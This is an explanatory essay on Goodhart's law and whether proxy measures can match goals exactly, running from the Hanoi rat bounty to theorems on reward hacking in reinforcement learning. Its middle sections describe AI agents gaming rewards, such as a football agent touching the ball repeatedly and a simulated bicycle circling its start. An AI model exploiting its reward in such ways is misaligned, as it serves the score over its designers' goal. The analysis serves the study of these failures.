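# Whether an Instrumental Measure Can Ever Match a Terminal Value Exactly

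## Terminal values, the measures that stand in for them, and the claim that the two never fully match

A terminal value is something that a person, an organisation or any other goal-directed system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental measure, which many writers call a proxy, is an observable quantity that the system scores and pursues because it seems to indicate or promote that value. For example, a school system that wants educated pupils scores their tests, and an animal that needs nutrition responds to sweetness. Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have all described cases in which the proxy rises while progress towards the goal stalls or reverses. Some people conclude from such cases that no measure can ever fully track the goal it serves.

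### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French officials who ran Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague. Medical researchers had recently traced the spread of the disease to rats and their fleas, and rats had moved into the sewers that the French had just built under their own quarter. The officials hired Vietnamese crews to kill the rats. The crews killed 7,442 on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, according to daily tallies that the historian Michael Vann found in a colonial archive in the 1990s, some of which he read out on the radio programme Freakonomics. The killing made no visible difference. A single pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 offspring a year, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*.

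At first the officials wanted to see whole corpses. Vann explained to Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that they then realised they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall and asked for only the tails. They also opened the bounty to everyone in the city, at one cent a tail, and tails arrived by the thousand. After about three months the officials discovered live rats without tails. Residents were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed, villagers on the edge of the city were farming rats, and smugglers were bringing in more from all over northern Vietnam. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious to find their money "actually increasing the number of rats".

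Accounts of the ending differ. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, write that people freed the worthless rats when the programme stopped, and that the rat population surged. Vann mentions no mass release when he tells the story to Gilbert or, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, to Franceschini. The well-known story of a cobra bounty in colonial Delhi ends with a mass release, and one story may have influenced the other. An increase in rats is a reasonable inference from the farms and the smuggling, but no one can put a figure on it because nobody counted the living rats. Vann describes even the daily count of dead ones as a best guess. There is much better evidence that a tail stopped being proof of a dead rat.

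### Regulators, agents and selection pressure

In John and colleagues' terms, the colonial administration was the regulator, the party that has the goal and hands out the rewards. The people who brought in the tails were the agents, the parties that the regulator rewards or selects by the measure. An agent need not be human, conscious or even active, but it must have several ways of producing the measure. A Hanoi resident could produce a tail by killing a rat, maiming one or raising one, and the bounty was the same for all three.

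Selection pressure is how strongly a regulator or an impersonal process favours options that score high on the measure. Hanoi's officials raised it when they extended the bounty from the sewer crews to the whole population, and a larger reward would have raised it too. Extending the bounty gave thousands of people a reason to look for an easy way to produce tails without killing rats, which might have gone unnoticed for years under weaker pressure.

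The officials' terminal value was keeping plague out of the city. John and colleagues give the goal as a smaller rat population, which is the natural choice for an analysis of the bounty, but the rat population was itself a stand-in for the threat of plague, just as tails and corpses were stand-ins for the rat population. After the hunt failed, the administration turned to quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing the bodies of the dead. These measures angered residents, and Vann thinks they did more against the plague than the bounty had. Even an exact count of living rats would not have measured the effect of a quarantine.

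### Which systems have goals

The general claim covers any goal-directed system, meaning anything that feedback steers towards some state, whether or not it is aware of that state. A river reliably reaches the sea but is not goal-directed, because nothing in it registers its distance from the sea and corrects its course.

The claim applies even to a thermostat. The householder wants a warm room, but the thermostat measures the temperature at only one spot on the wall, and it switches the heating on below a set point and off above it. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the heating goes off while the far end of the room stays cold. But almost nothing in this system could exploit the gap between measure and goal as the Hanoi residents did, because the boiler has only one way to warm the sensor and does not search for others.

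A peahen choosing a mate is a more complicated case. John and colleagues treat the choosing females as the regulator, the peacocks as the agents, plumage as the measure, the fitness of the offspring as the goal and the chance to mate as the reward. The peahen need not have any of this in mind. Biologists attribute the goal to her because it explains her behaviour efficiently, a practice they call teleonomic reasoning. The peacocks need not intend to deceive her either. If an inherited trait gives a feeble bird impressive plumage, mate choice will spread that trait.

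Governments can state their goals. Some are simple, such as fewer rats, but others, such as social welfare or better education, are hard to define precisely. A government can also be the regulator in one relationship and an agent in another. For example, it sets targets for schools, while voters judge it by their own measures.

In each of these cases someone has to identify the goal separately from the measure, and that choice can be disputed. An observer could insist that the thermostat's goal is simply a sensor reading of 20 degrees, in which case the measure and the goal are the same thing and the lamp has caused no failure. In economics, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy held that an addict's drug-taking by definition reflects the addict's preferences. John and colleagues reply that this definition rules out any conflict between what the brain's reward signals favour and what is good for the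 person. The claim that measures never match goals has content only where the goal has some basis independent of the measure, whether in a designer's purpose, in natural selection or in what people would endorse on reflection.

### From Goodhart's remark to a slogan

The best-known precursor of the claim concerns correlations, and is narrower than its reputation suggests. In a 1975 paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." Suppose that the stock of money has moved in step with spending for years, and a central bank starts to restrict the money stock in order to control spending. Banks and their customers then have a reason to invent forms of credit that the restriction does not cover, and the correlation weakens. In 1976 the American economist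 Robert Lucas made the related point that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people who understand the new policy will behave differently.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar idea independently, and versions of his law go back to 1969. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". These are two separate predictions, both matters of degree, one about the indicator and the other about the thing it indicates. His example was school tests, which "may well be valuable indicators" of achievement under normal teaching, but lose that value and distort the teaching once scores become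 its aim.

Writers dropped the hedges from Goodhart's law in the 1990s. In a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin gave the law as the principle that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a paper on audit in British universities, took the idea from Hoskin and put it in the form that now circulates under Goodhart's name, that once people turn a measure into a target, "it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart had written that a statistical regularity, which is a relation between two quantities, "will tend to collapse", whereas Strathern's version is about a single measure and says it "ceases to be" good. Her own example was milder, that the more universities expect every student to get an upper-second-class degree, the worse that grade becomes at telling students apart. Later writers hardened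 the wording further. Mario Biagioli, a historian of science, wrote in 2016 that "all metrics of scientific evaluation are bound to be abused".

None of these writers proved that a perfect match is impossible, or set out to. Goodhart and Campbell generalised from policy experience, while Hoskin and Strathern were describing a culture of audit. Even if their formulations held without exception, the stronger claim would not follow. The slogan that a measure ceases to be good when it becomes a target implies that the measure was good beforehand, but does not specify how good. It applies only to measures used as targets, and it does not explain why a measure should deteriorate when the only available way to raise it is to advance the goal.

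### Three claims under one name

People who cite Goodhart's law may mean that every measure is inexact, that pursuing a measure makes it less exact, or that pursuing it far enough does harm. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

A measure can be inexact regardless of anyone's incentives. Even if every rat catcher in Hanoi had been honest, the number of corpses would still have been a poor guide to the number of living rats, because it did not account for births or for rats arriving by ship and train. The thermostat's reading is inexact in the same way, and it stays equally inexact however long the heating runs.

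If pursuing a measure makes it less exact, something must cause the change. In Hanoi, the cause was the bounty on rat tails. At first a tail usually came from a dead rat, but some weeks later it might have come from a live one on a farm. John and colleagues call this kind of divergence proxy failure, by analogy with "market failure", and do not mean that the measure becomes useless. They argue that a pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever regulators reward an imperfect proxy in a complex enough system, but they add that the pressure "does not guarantee failure". School grades, for example, can inflate year after year and may still carry information.

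A measure does harm, beyond losing accuracy, when pursuing it leaves the goal worse off than if nobody had pursued it. If the residents of Hanoi had forged rat tails out of string, the tail count would have become worthless and the city would have lost its money, but there would have been no more rats than before. Breeding rats for their tails did harm because it raised the count by adding to the population the city wanted to reduce. John and colleagues note that their standard causal diagram, in which agents divert effort away from the goal, needs an additional arrow to represent Hanoi.

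A more recent bounty shows how hard it can be to establish harm even when someone does monitor the goal. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, began to pay hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher who was tracking and trapping the pigs at the time, told Freakonomics that there were around 1,000 when the bounty started. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more than that, but his data showed that the population had doubled. Some hunters claimed implausible numbers of kills in places where he knew there were few pigs, and local meat processors said that people had asked them for spare tails. But a drought had also just ended, and the post was giving hunters waste food from its cafeterias as bait, which fed far more pigs than the hunters shot. False tails would explain why the count misled the officials but not why the pigs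 multiplied, which the rain and the bait explain better. Because the bait was part of the bounty programme, the programme probably did some harm, though by a different route from the one in Hanoi.

Stories like these are good evidence that pursuing a measure can spoil it, and fair evidence that doing so sometimes damages the goal. They give little support to the claim that a measure can never match a goal exactly. Because that claim is universal, it needs an argument that covers the thermostat as well as the rat bounty, and a single exact measure of an independently specified goal would refute it. Whether the claim holds also depends on what kind of match is meant. A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy gives the wrong weight for every parcel but still ranks parcels correctly by weight.

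## What would count as a perfect match

A scale that reads two kilograms too heavy is good enough for a driver who wants to load the heaviest parcels first, but not for a post office that refuses parcels over 20 kilograms, because the post office would turn away a 19-kilogram parcel. Whether a measure matches a goal perfectly therefore depends on how much of the goal it has to reproduce. An argument that rules out a perfect match by one standard may not rule it out by another.

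The standards are easiest to state in numbers. Let V(x) be the value of option x according to the goal, and M(x) its score on the measure. An option is anything a goal-directed system might choose, such as a parcel, a teaching method or a ten-year plan. This assumes that numbers can represent the goal, which may not be true of every goal.

### Eight standards, from strict to loose

- The measure and the goal have identical values if M(x) = V(x) for every option. An accurate scale meets this standard.
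- They are the same up to scale and zero point if M(x) = aV(x) + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. The heavy scale qualifies, with a = 1 and b = 2, and so does a Fahrenheit thermometer for someone who thinks in Celsius.
- They are order-equivalent if the measure ranks every pair of options exactly as the goal does, including ties. The finishing order of a race is order-equivalent to the runners' speeds, though it does not show how close the race was.
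- The measure is unhackable if there is no pair of options for which M(x) > M(y) but V(x) < V(y). Ties are harmless by this standard. A pass-or-fail result is unhackable as a measure of exam marks, although it treats a bare pass and a perfect paper alike.
- They have the same best option if the options with the highest score are exactly those with the highest value. The ranking of the rest does not matter.
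- The measure has bounded loss if choosing the highest score never costs more than a fixed amount ε, compared with choosing the best option.
- They agree near the present state if every small change from the current position that raises the measure also raises the value of the goal.
- They are merely correlated if, across some population of options, higher scores tend to go with higher values.

If a measure gives every option the same value as the terminal value does, the two also match up to a change of scale and zero point. That guarantees that they rank options in the same order, which in turn guarantees that the measure is unhackable, meaning it never ranks two options the wrong way round. Weaker kinds of match are only roughly ordered. For example, a measure that gives every option the same score is unhackable but doesn't help find the best one. Agreement near the present state also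 doesn't limit the loss from going further, just as each small increase in a low dose of a drug may help the patient until the dose becomes toxic.

The table shows five measures of a goal that gives the options A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 2. Each measure meets one standard but fails a stricter one.

| | A | B | C | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Measure P | 10 | 12 | 14 | Same up to scale and zero point | Identical values |
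| Measure Q | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | Order-equivalent | Same up to scale and zero point |
| Measure R | 0 | 2 | 2 | Unhackable | Order-equivalent |
| Measure S | 1 | 0 | 2 | Same best option | Unhackable |
| Measure T | 0 | 2 | 1 | Loss of at most 1 | Same best option |

Measures S and T each have a correlation of 0.5 with the goal across the three options. Choosing the option that scores highest on S yields the best option, but choosing the one that scores highest on T gives up half of the available value. A correlation coefficient alone therefore does not show how good the top-scoring option will be.

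A limit on a measure's error is more informative. Suppose M(x) is never more than c away from V(x). In the worst case, the top-scoring option's score is c too high and the best option's score is c too low, so choosing the top-scoring option loses at most 2c in value.

### The set of options

Each standard applies to a particular set of options, so a measure can meet it for one set and fail it for another. With all three options available, the best one scores highest on measure S. If option C is removed, the worse of the remaining two scores highest, because S puts A above B. If A is removed instead, S ranks the remaining two correctly. Adding options can also end a match, as it did in Hanoi once residents began to cut the tails off live rats.

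*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the point with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot scores 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its score is unhackable, meaning that no combination scores higher than another while being worth less. If it scores only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the second.

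Ignoring differences in importance can be harmless too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a count of clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the count becomes hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (3).

Skalse and colleagues suggest an intuitive rule that omitting details is safe if together they matter less than any single detail that remains. This works when the remaining details are about equally important, but not in general. Suppose the attic is worth 3, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 1.5, and the measure omits only the kitchen. The attic alone then scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together (3 against 2), even though it is worth less (3 against 3.5). The only dependable test for the robot is to compare every pair of room combinations.

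### Lotteries and other mixtures

Mixing options enlarges the set in a way that is easy to overlook. Measure Q gives A, B and C the scores 0, 1.5 and 2, so it ranks them exactly as the goal does. Now add a lottery with a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C. By the goal, the lottery is worth

0.45 × 0 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.1

on average, and it has the same average score on measure Q. But B is worth 1 by the goal and scores 1.5 on the measure. The goal therefore ranks the lottery above B, and the measure ranks B above the lottery. The same reversal occurs for any lottery between A and C in which the chance of C is more than 50% and less than 75%.

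The reversal is possible because the ranking of lotteries over A, B and C depends on how far apart the three outcomes are, not just on their order. B lies halfway from A to C on the goal's scale but three quarters of the way on measure Q.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, ranks lotteries by the average value of their outcomes. On this theory, an agent's choices among lotteries determine the values of the outcomes except for their scale and zero point. Suppose the agent prefers C to B and B to A. If A is set to 0 and C to 1, the value of B is the chance of C at which a lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Two measures that rank every lottery alike must therefore give the same value for B, and for any other outcome between A and C, once they share a zero and a unit. When the options include lotteries, it is not enough for a measure to rank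 the basic outcomes in the same order.

The same problem can arise without a gamble. Suppose one treatment leaves 55 of 100 patients in condition C and 45 in condition A, and another leaves all 100 in condition B. If a hospital's goal is the total benefit to its patients, choosing between the treatments involves the same arithmetic as choosing between the lottery and B. An administrator who ranked the three conditions correctly but misjudged how much better one is than another could choose the wrong treatment.

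The cleaning robot's score for the attic and bedroom also fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 and is worth 1. A 90% chance of cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, and otherwise cleaning nothing, scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.8.

### The unhackability theorem

Skalse and colleagues proved that something similar happens to almost every inexact measure in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The program, or agent, moves through a finite number of states. In each state it takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. The options here are policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state.

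A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The value J(π) of a policy π is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it.

Let J₁ be the value of a policy by the goal and J₂ its value by the measure. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

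J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if switching from one available policy to another never raises the value under one function while lowering it under the other. They are equivalent if they rank all the available policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every available policy the same value.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all slight variations on it. On such a set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, contains an open set. An unhackable measure must therefore rank all these policies exactly as the goal does, unless the measure or the goal is constant. This holds in every finite environment.

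The reasoning in the lottery example also applies to any agent that can choose at random between two policies at the outset. If the goal and the measure are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. By each standard, any other policy lies some fraction of the way from worst to best. Suppose this fraction is 0.5 by the goal and 0.7 by the measure. A lottery that follows the best policy with probability 0.6, and otherwise the worst, is then better than that policy by the goal and worse by the measure. To avoid such reversals, the two fractions must be equal for every policy.

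An agent that chooses its action from the current state alone cannot remember the result of an initial coin toss, so the proof for such agents takes a geometric route. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The value of the policy is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. Each policy is thus a point in a space, with its F numbers as coordinates, and value is a linear function of position. In two dimensions, the policies of equal value would lie along straight, parallel lines, like the contour lines of an evenly sloping hillside.

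Imagine two such maps laid over each other, one for the goal and one for the measure. If their contour lines cross at some policy, a wedge next to the crossing is higher on one map and lower on the other than at the crossing itself. An open set of policies fills the space around the crossing, so some policy lies in the wedge, and the pair is hackable. The pair avoids this only if the contour lines coincide and both hillsides rise in the same direction. Because both slopes are even, lines that coincide in one small area coincide across the whole map. The values of the policies are then the same up to scale and zero point, which is more than the theorem states.

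The paper's abstract shortens this to the claim that, once policies may be random, two reward functions are unhackable only if "one of them is constant". Taken literally, this is wrong. Any reward function and the same function multiplied by two are unhackable, and neither has to be constant. The theorem in the body of the paper allows for such pairs. It rules out a more convenient kind of measure, one that ignores some distinctions in the goal but still never ranks a worse policy above a better one. It does not show that an exact match is impossible or unsafe.

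The theorem still applies when the options are limited to policies whose value is within some small amount of the best, or to policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the result differently, by comparing gradients, the directions in which the two values rise fastest as the policy changes. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, some small change to it raises one value and lowers the other. If they point the same way throughout even a small region, the two rankings agree everywhere. For these agents, complete agreement near the present policy therefore amounts to order-equivalence. This is because a policy that gives every action at least a small probability already samples everything in the environment, including the toxic doses in the drug example.

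### Finite sets of policies

The prospects are better if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, as it does when it never acts at random in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that every goal then has a non-trivial measure that is unhackable without being equivalent to the goal. The robot's score for the attic and bedroom is one such measure.

Their proof gradually changes the goal's reward function into its exact opposite. Along the way, every strict ranking of two policies must pass through a tie before it reverses. The reward function at the first such tie is unhackable, because no ranking has reversed yet, but it is no longer equivalent to the goal.

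*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small but necessary correction to the original theorem by adding the condition that the policies, as points in the space of F numbers, must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, making them tie makes the measure constant. If three policies do not lie on one line, there is a path on which two of them tie while the third remains distinct.

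The theorem guarantees only that a suitable measure exists. That measure may differ from the goal only in treating two policies as equally good, and it may be no easier to observe than the goal. Skalse and colleagues also study a stricter type of unhackable measure called a simplification, which may turn the goal's strict preferences into ties but must preserve all the ties the goal already has. Some goals have no non-trivial simplification even on a finite set of policies, because they contain so many ties that preserving them all leaves no room to add another.

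For infinite sets that contain no open set, the results depend on the set. Suppose the goal ranks policy A above B and B above C, and the options are A and every mixture of B and C. A measure that ranks A first and ties B, C and all their mixtures is unhackable. But on some other infinite sets, a measure that creates the same tie reverses the goal's ranking of two mixed policies.

### How much a reversal matters

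The theorem does not show how much value is lost by using an inexact measure. If measure Q scored B at 1.001 instead of 1.5, it would still be hackable, because a lottery with a 50.02% chance of C would be better than B by the goal and worse by the measure. But choosing by the measure among A, B, C and their lotteries could never lose more than 0.001. This measure and one that leads to disaster would both count as hackable.

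The theorem also doesn't show that an agent trained on the measure will ever reach a policy that is worse for the goal. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is "arguably too strict". One reason is that the definition is symmetrical. A policy that scores badly but does great good counts against the measure, even if an agent pursuing a high score would never find that policy. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

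They suggest counting a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε in true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar idea for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. It counts a reversal only if the policies' values in the model and in the real environment differ by more than ε in opposite directions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ, a simple version of the paper's bound limits such reversals to about δ/(1 − γ)². This is 100δ for an agent that looks about ten steps ahead (γ = 0.9) and 10,000δ for one that looks about a hundred steps ahead (γ = 0.99), so a small model error that is tolerable for the first agent can be intolerable for the second.

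Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a looser standard. They call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and define reward hacking for measures that correlate with the true reward, in order to separate reasonable measures from those unrelated to the goal. That aim is sensible for someone who has to choose among imperfect measures, but the stricter standard of unhackability is more useful for asking whether a perfect match is possible.

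### Different rewards with the same ranking

Reinforcement learning also provides a large family of measures that differ from the goal and still rank every policy exactly as it does. They come from reward shaping, in which programmers add smaller rewards for signs of progress because an agent rewarded only for completing a long task may learn very slowly. The extra rewards can easily distort the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

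Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. They start by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like altitude. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the original reward, the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the agent gains points for climbing and loses the same number for going back down. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

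[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the term −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the second bracket's γ²Φ(s₂) cancels the third's −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. All that remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, the first of these terms shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, and its policy has no influence on that. Every policy's value changes by the same constant, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

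A small example shows why the potential matters. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes a bicycle on a row of four points that lead to a goal. Each step costs 1 point, the last move to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, one step forward and one step back earn a net 1 point, so the bicycle does better by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle learned to circle its starting point because its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away.

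Klassen's solution gives the four points potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Each step forward still earns 3 extra points, but each step back now loses 3 points. Riding straight from the first point to the goal was worth 97 points and is now worth 106. The same ride with one step back and one step forward again was worth 95 and is now worth 104. Both routes gain exactly 9 points, so the detour is still worse by 2. The goal's potential doesn't have to be zero here, because every completed ride ends in the same place.

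By the standards above, the new reward matches the original when the options are complete policies, because the two then differ only in their zero point. When the options are individual moves, the two can differ as much as the designer likes and may even rank the moves in opposite ways. This difference can be useful, since Ng and his co-authors found that well-chosen potentials greatly reduced the time an agent needed to learn.

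They also proved a converse, that apart from changes of scale and zero point, only an extra reward of this form is certain to preserve the best policies when nothing else is known about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that this holds even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that the agent might still be able to control which of the possible moves it makes. Since extra rewards of this form also preserve the whole ranking, any extra reward that keeps the same best policies in all these environments also preserves the rest of the ranking.

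In a single known environment, having the same best option is a much weaker requirement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows in an appendix how to make any chosen policy optimal, by giving a reward of 0 for every action the policy might take and −1 for every other action. If the goal has a single best policy, and that policy never acts at random, a measure built this way has the same single best policy. But the designer has to know the best policy before writing the measure, and the measure can't be used to tell which of two imperfect policies is better.

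Potential-based shaping has a similar limitation. It shows that a reward function other than the goal's own can rank policies as the goal does. But the designer gets this match by adding something to the true reward, and so must already be able to provide the true reward. The officials in Hanoi could not have used this method because they could not count the living rats.

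## The argument that every regulator must use an imperfect measure

John and colleagues argue that nearly every regulator is in a similar position to the officials in Hanoi. They say regulators must rely on an imperfect measure because regulators cannot observe most goals directly, cannot foresee all the consequences of what agents do, and need a single scale to rank options. Once agents gain from scoring well on the measure, the resulting pressure pushes it further from the goal.

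John and colleagues, in their reply to the twenty commentaries published with their article, distinguish open failure, in which a measure is poor from the start, from closed failure, in which pursuing the measure makes it worse. The two can call for opposite remedies. One commentator, Szocik, argued that quotas for women and non-white people in positions of power do not end sexism or racism, partly because they do nothing for most women in the world. John and colleagues class this as an open failure, which wider quotas might reduce. But if quotas provoke a backlash against the people they are meant to help, the failure is closed, and wider quotas could make it worse.

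### Goals that regulators cannot observe

John and colleagues call the first limit legibility, a term they take from the political scientist James Scott. Even a continuous census of Hanoi's rats would not have been enough, because a citywide count does not show who killed which rat. Suppose the city had shared a bonus equally among 1,000 residents whenever the rat population fell. Each resident would have received only a thousandth of the reward for his own kills and could have left the work to the others, which economists call the free-rider problem. A measure used to pay individuals has to register each person's contribution as well as the state of the goal.

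The paper calls doing without proxies "often very difficult or impossible", which leaves room for exceptions. Even a goal that nobody can observe directly may have an exact measure. Nobody sees the mass of a parcel, only the reading on a scale, and engineers can sometimes reconstruct a hidden state exactly from their instruments. Limited legibility means that a regulator has to work through some intermediate quantity, but it does not show how closely that quantity follows the goal.

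John and colleagues add that every decision-making system is physical and therefore finite, so its measures are limited by its eyes, brain or instruments. A finite instrument has only finitely many readings, so it cannot exactly match a goal that varies continuously. But finiteness doesn't prevent an exact match when the goal comes in whole units. For example, a turnstile with a four-digit counter can count up to 9,999 visitors without error.

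### Prediction and the good regulator theorem

John and colleagues accept that in very simple systems a regulator may be able to represent everything that matters to the goal. In complex biological or social systems, they argue, a perfect measure would imply a "Laplacian demon", a model that can predict every future state of the world. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined such an all-knowing intellect in 1814. To support their argument, they cite Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, a paper from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

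The theorem in that paper is more modest than its title. A thermostat, the example in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, illustrates the set-up. The state of the system, S, is the temperature outside, the regulator's action, R, is to heat or cool, and together they determine an outcome, Z, the temperature indoors. The states occur with fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The entropy is

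H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

summed over all outcomes z. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and equals zero if the outcome is always the same.

In any given state of the system, all the actions that an optimal regulator ever takes must lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in cold weather a regulator sometimes heats and sometimes does nothing, with different indoor temperatures as a result. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in the right direction, would make the probabilities of the two temperatures more unequal. That always lowers the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. A designer can therefore keep just one of an optimal regulator's actions for each state without changing the outcome, which makes the regulator's action a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

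"Model" here means only this function. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators are equally successful without being models even in this sense, and call them unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that Conant and Ashby's paper therefore does not prove what its title claims. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. Modelers usually try to reconstruct a system's variables and structure from limited information, and the theorem does not show that a regulator must do that. The function can even be constant. If the indoor temperature depends only on the heater's setting, a heater set once and left alone is an optimal regulator.

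The theorem is therefore poor support for the demon. It covers how a regulator responds to the state of a system, not how it forecasts what an action will eventually lead to. It also assumes that the regulator can respond to the full state, and does not prove that the regulator must know that state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge. Entropy is itself an imperfect measure of good regulation. The temperature of a house that is always at 5 degrees has an entropy of zero, while that of a house at 19 degrees on half of all days and 21 on the others has an entropy of one bit, so the colder house counts as better regulated. Conant and Ashby began with a more natural definition, that the outcome must belong to a set of good outcomes. They switched to entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not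 measure on a scale.

Virgo and colleagues return to a set of good states and call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within that set forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple devices that regulate well without any apparent model.

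The 1970 paper even counts against the demon in one respect. A thermostat on an indoor wall reacts only after the room has cooled, so some variation always remains. A cow in an icy wind senses the cold at its skin and starts to produce heat before its blood cools, so a temperature recorder in its brain would show a rise without any earlier fall. Conant and Ashby write that regulation that responds directly to the cause of a disturbance "may, in principle, be made perfect".

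The prediction premise therefore needs support other than the theorem, and for some goals it has that support. A ministry that wants schools to prepare children for adult life has to reward teachers decades before it can see the results. But a regulator that can wait for the results doesn't need to predict them. Ranking options correctly also doesn't require predicting everything that affects them. If an unknown exchange rate will affect two investments equally, an investor can tell which is better without predicting the rate.

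John and colleagues also argue that a regulator's model can reflect only finitely many environments, while infinitely many are possible, and that the measure and the goal may differ in some of them. This is a serious problem for measures that arose from experience. Natural selection could not have adapted the brain to every chemical that triggers dopamine, which the brain uses as a signal of what is worth pursuing. But a finite rule can hold in infinitely many cases, as length times width gives the area of every rectangle. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a measure will match its goal in every environment, but it does not prove that the measure will fail in any of them.

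### The need for a single scale

The remaining premise is that regulators have to choose. John and colleagues argue that a system has to rank its options to consistently identify the better of any two, and that the ranking implies a number for each option. Consistency includes transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The number may summarise many inputs, and it may be only implicit in the system's choices.

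Consistent preferences over a finite list of options can always be represented by a score, such as the number of options each one beats. This is not always possible for continuous quantities. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave the counterexample of lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. A hospital would have such preferences if it preferred any gain in safety, however small, to any gain in comfort, and considered comfort only when two treatments were equally safe. It could compare any two treatments without contradicting itself, but if safety and comfort varied continuously, no single numerical score could reproduce its ranking.

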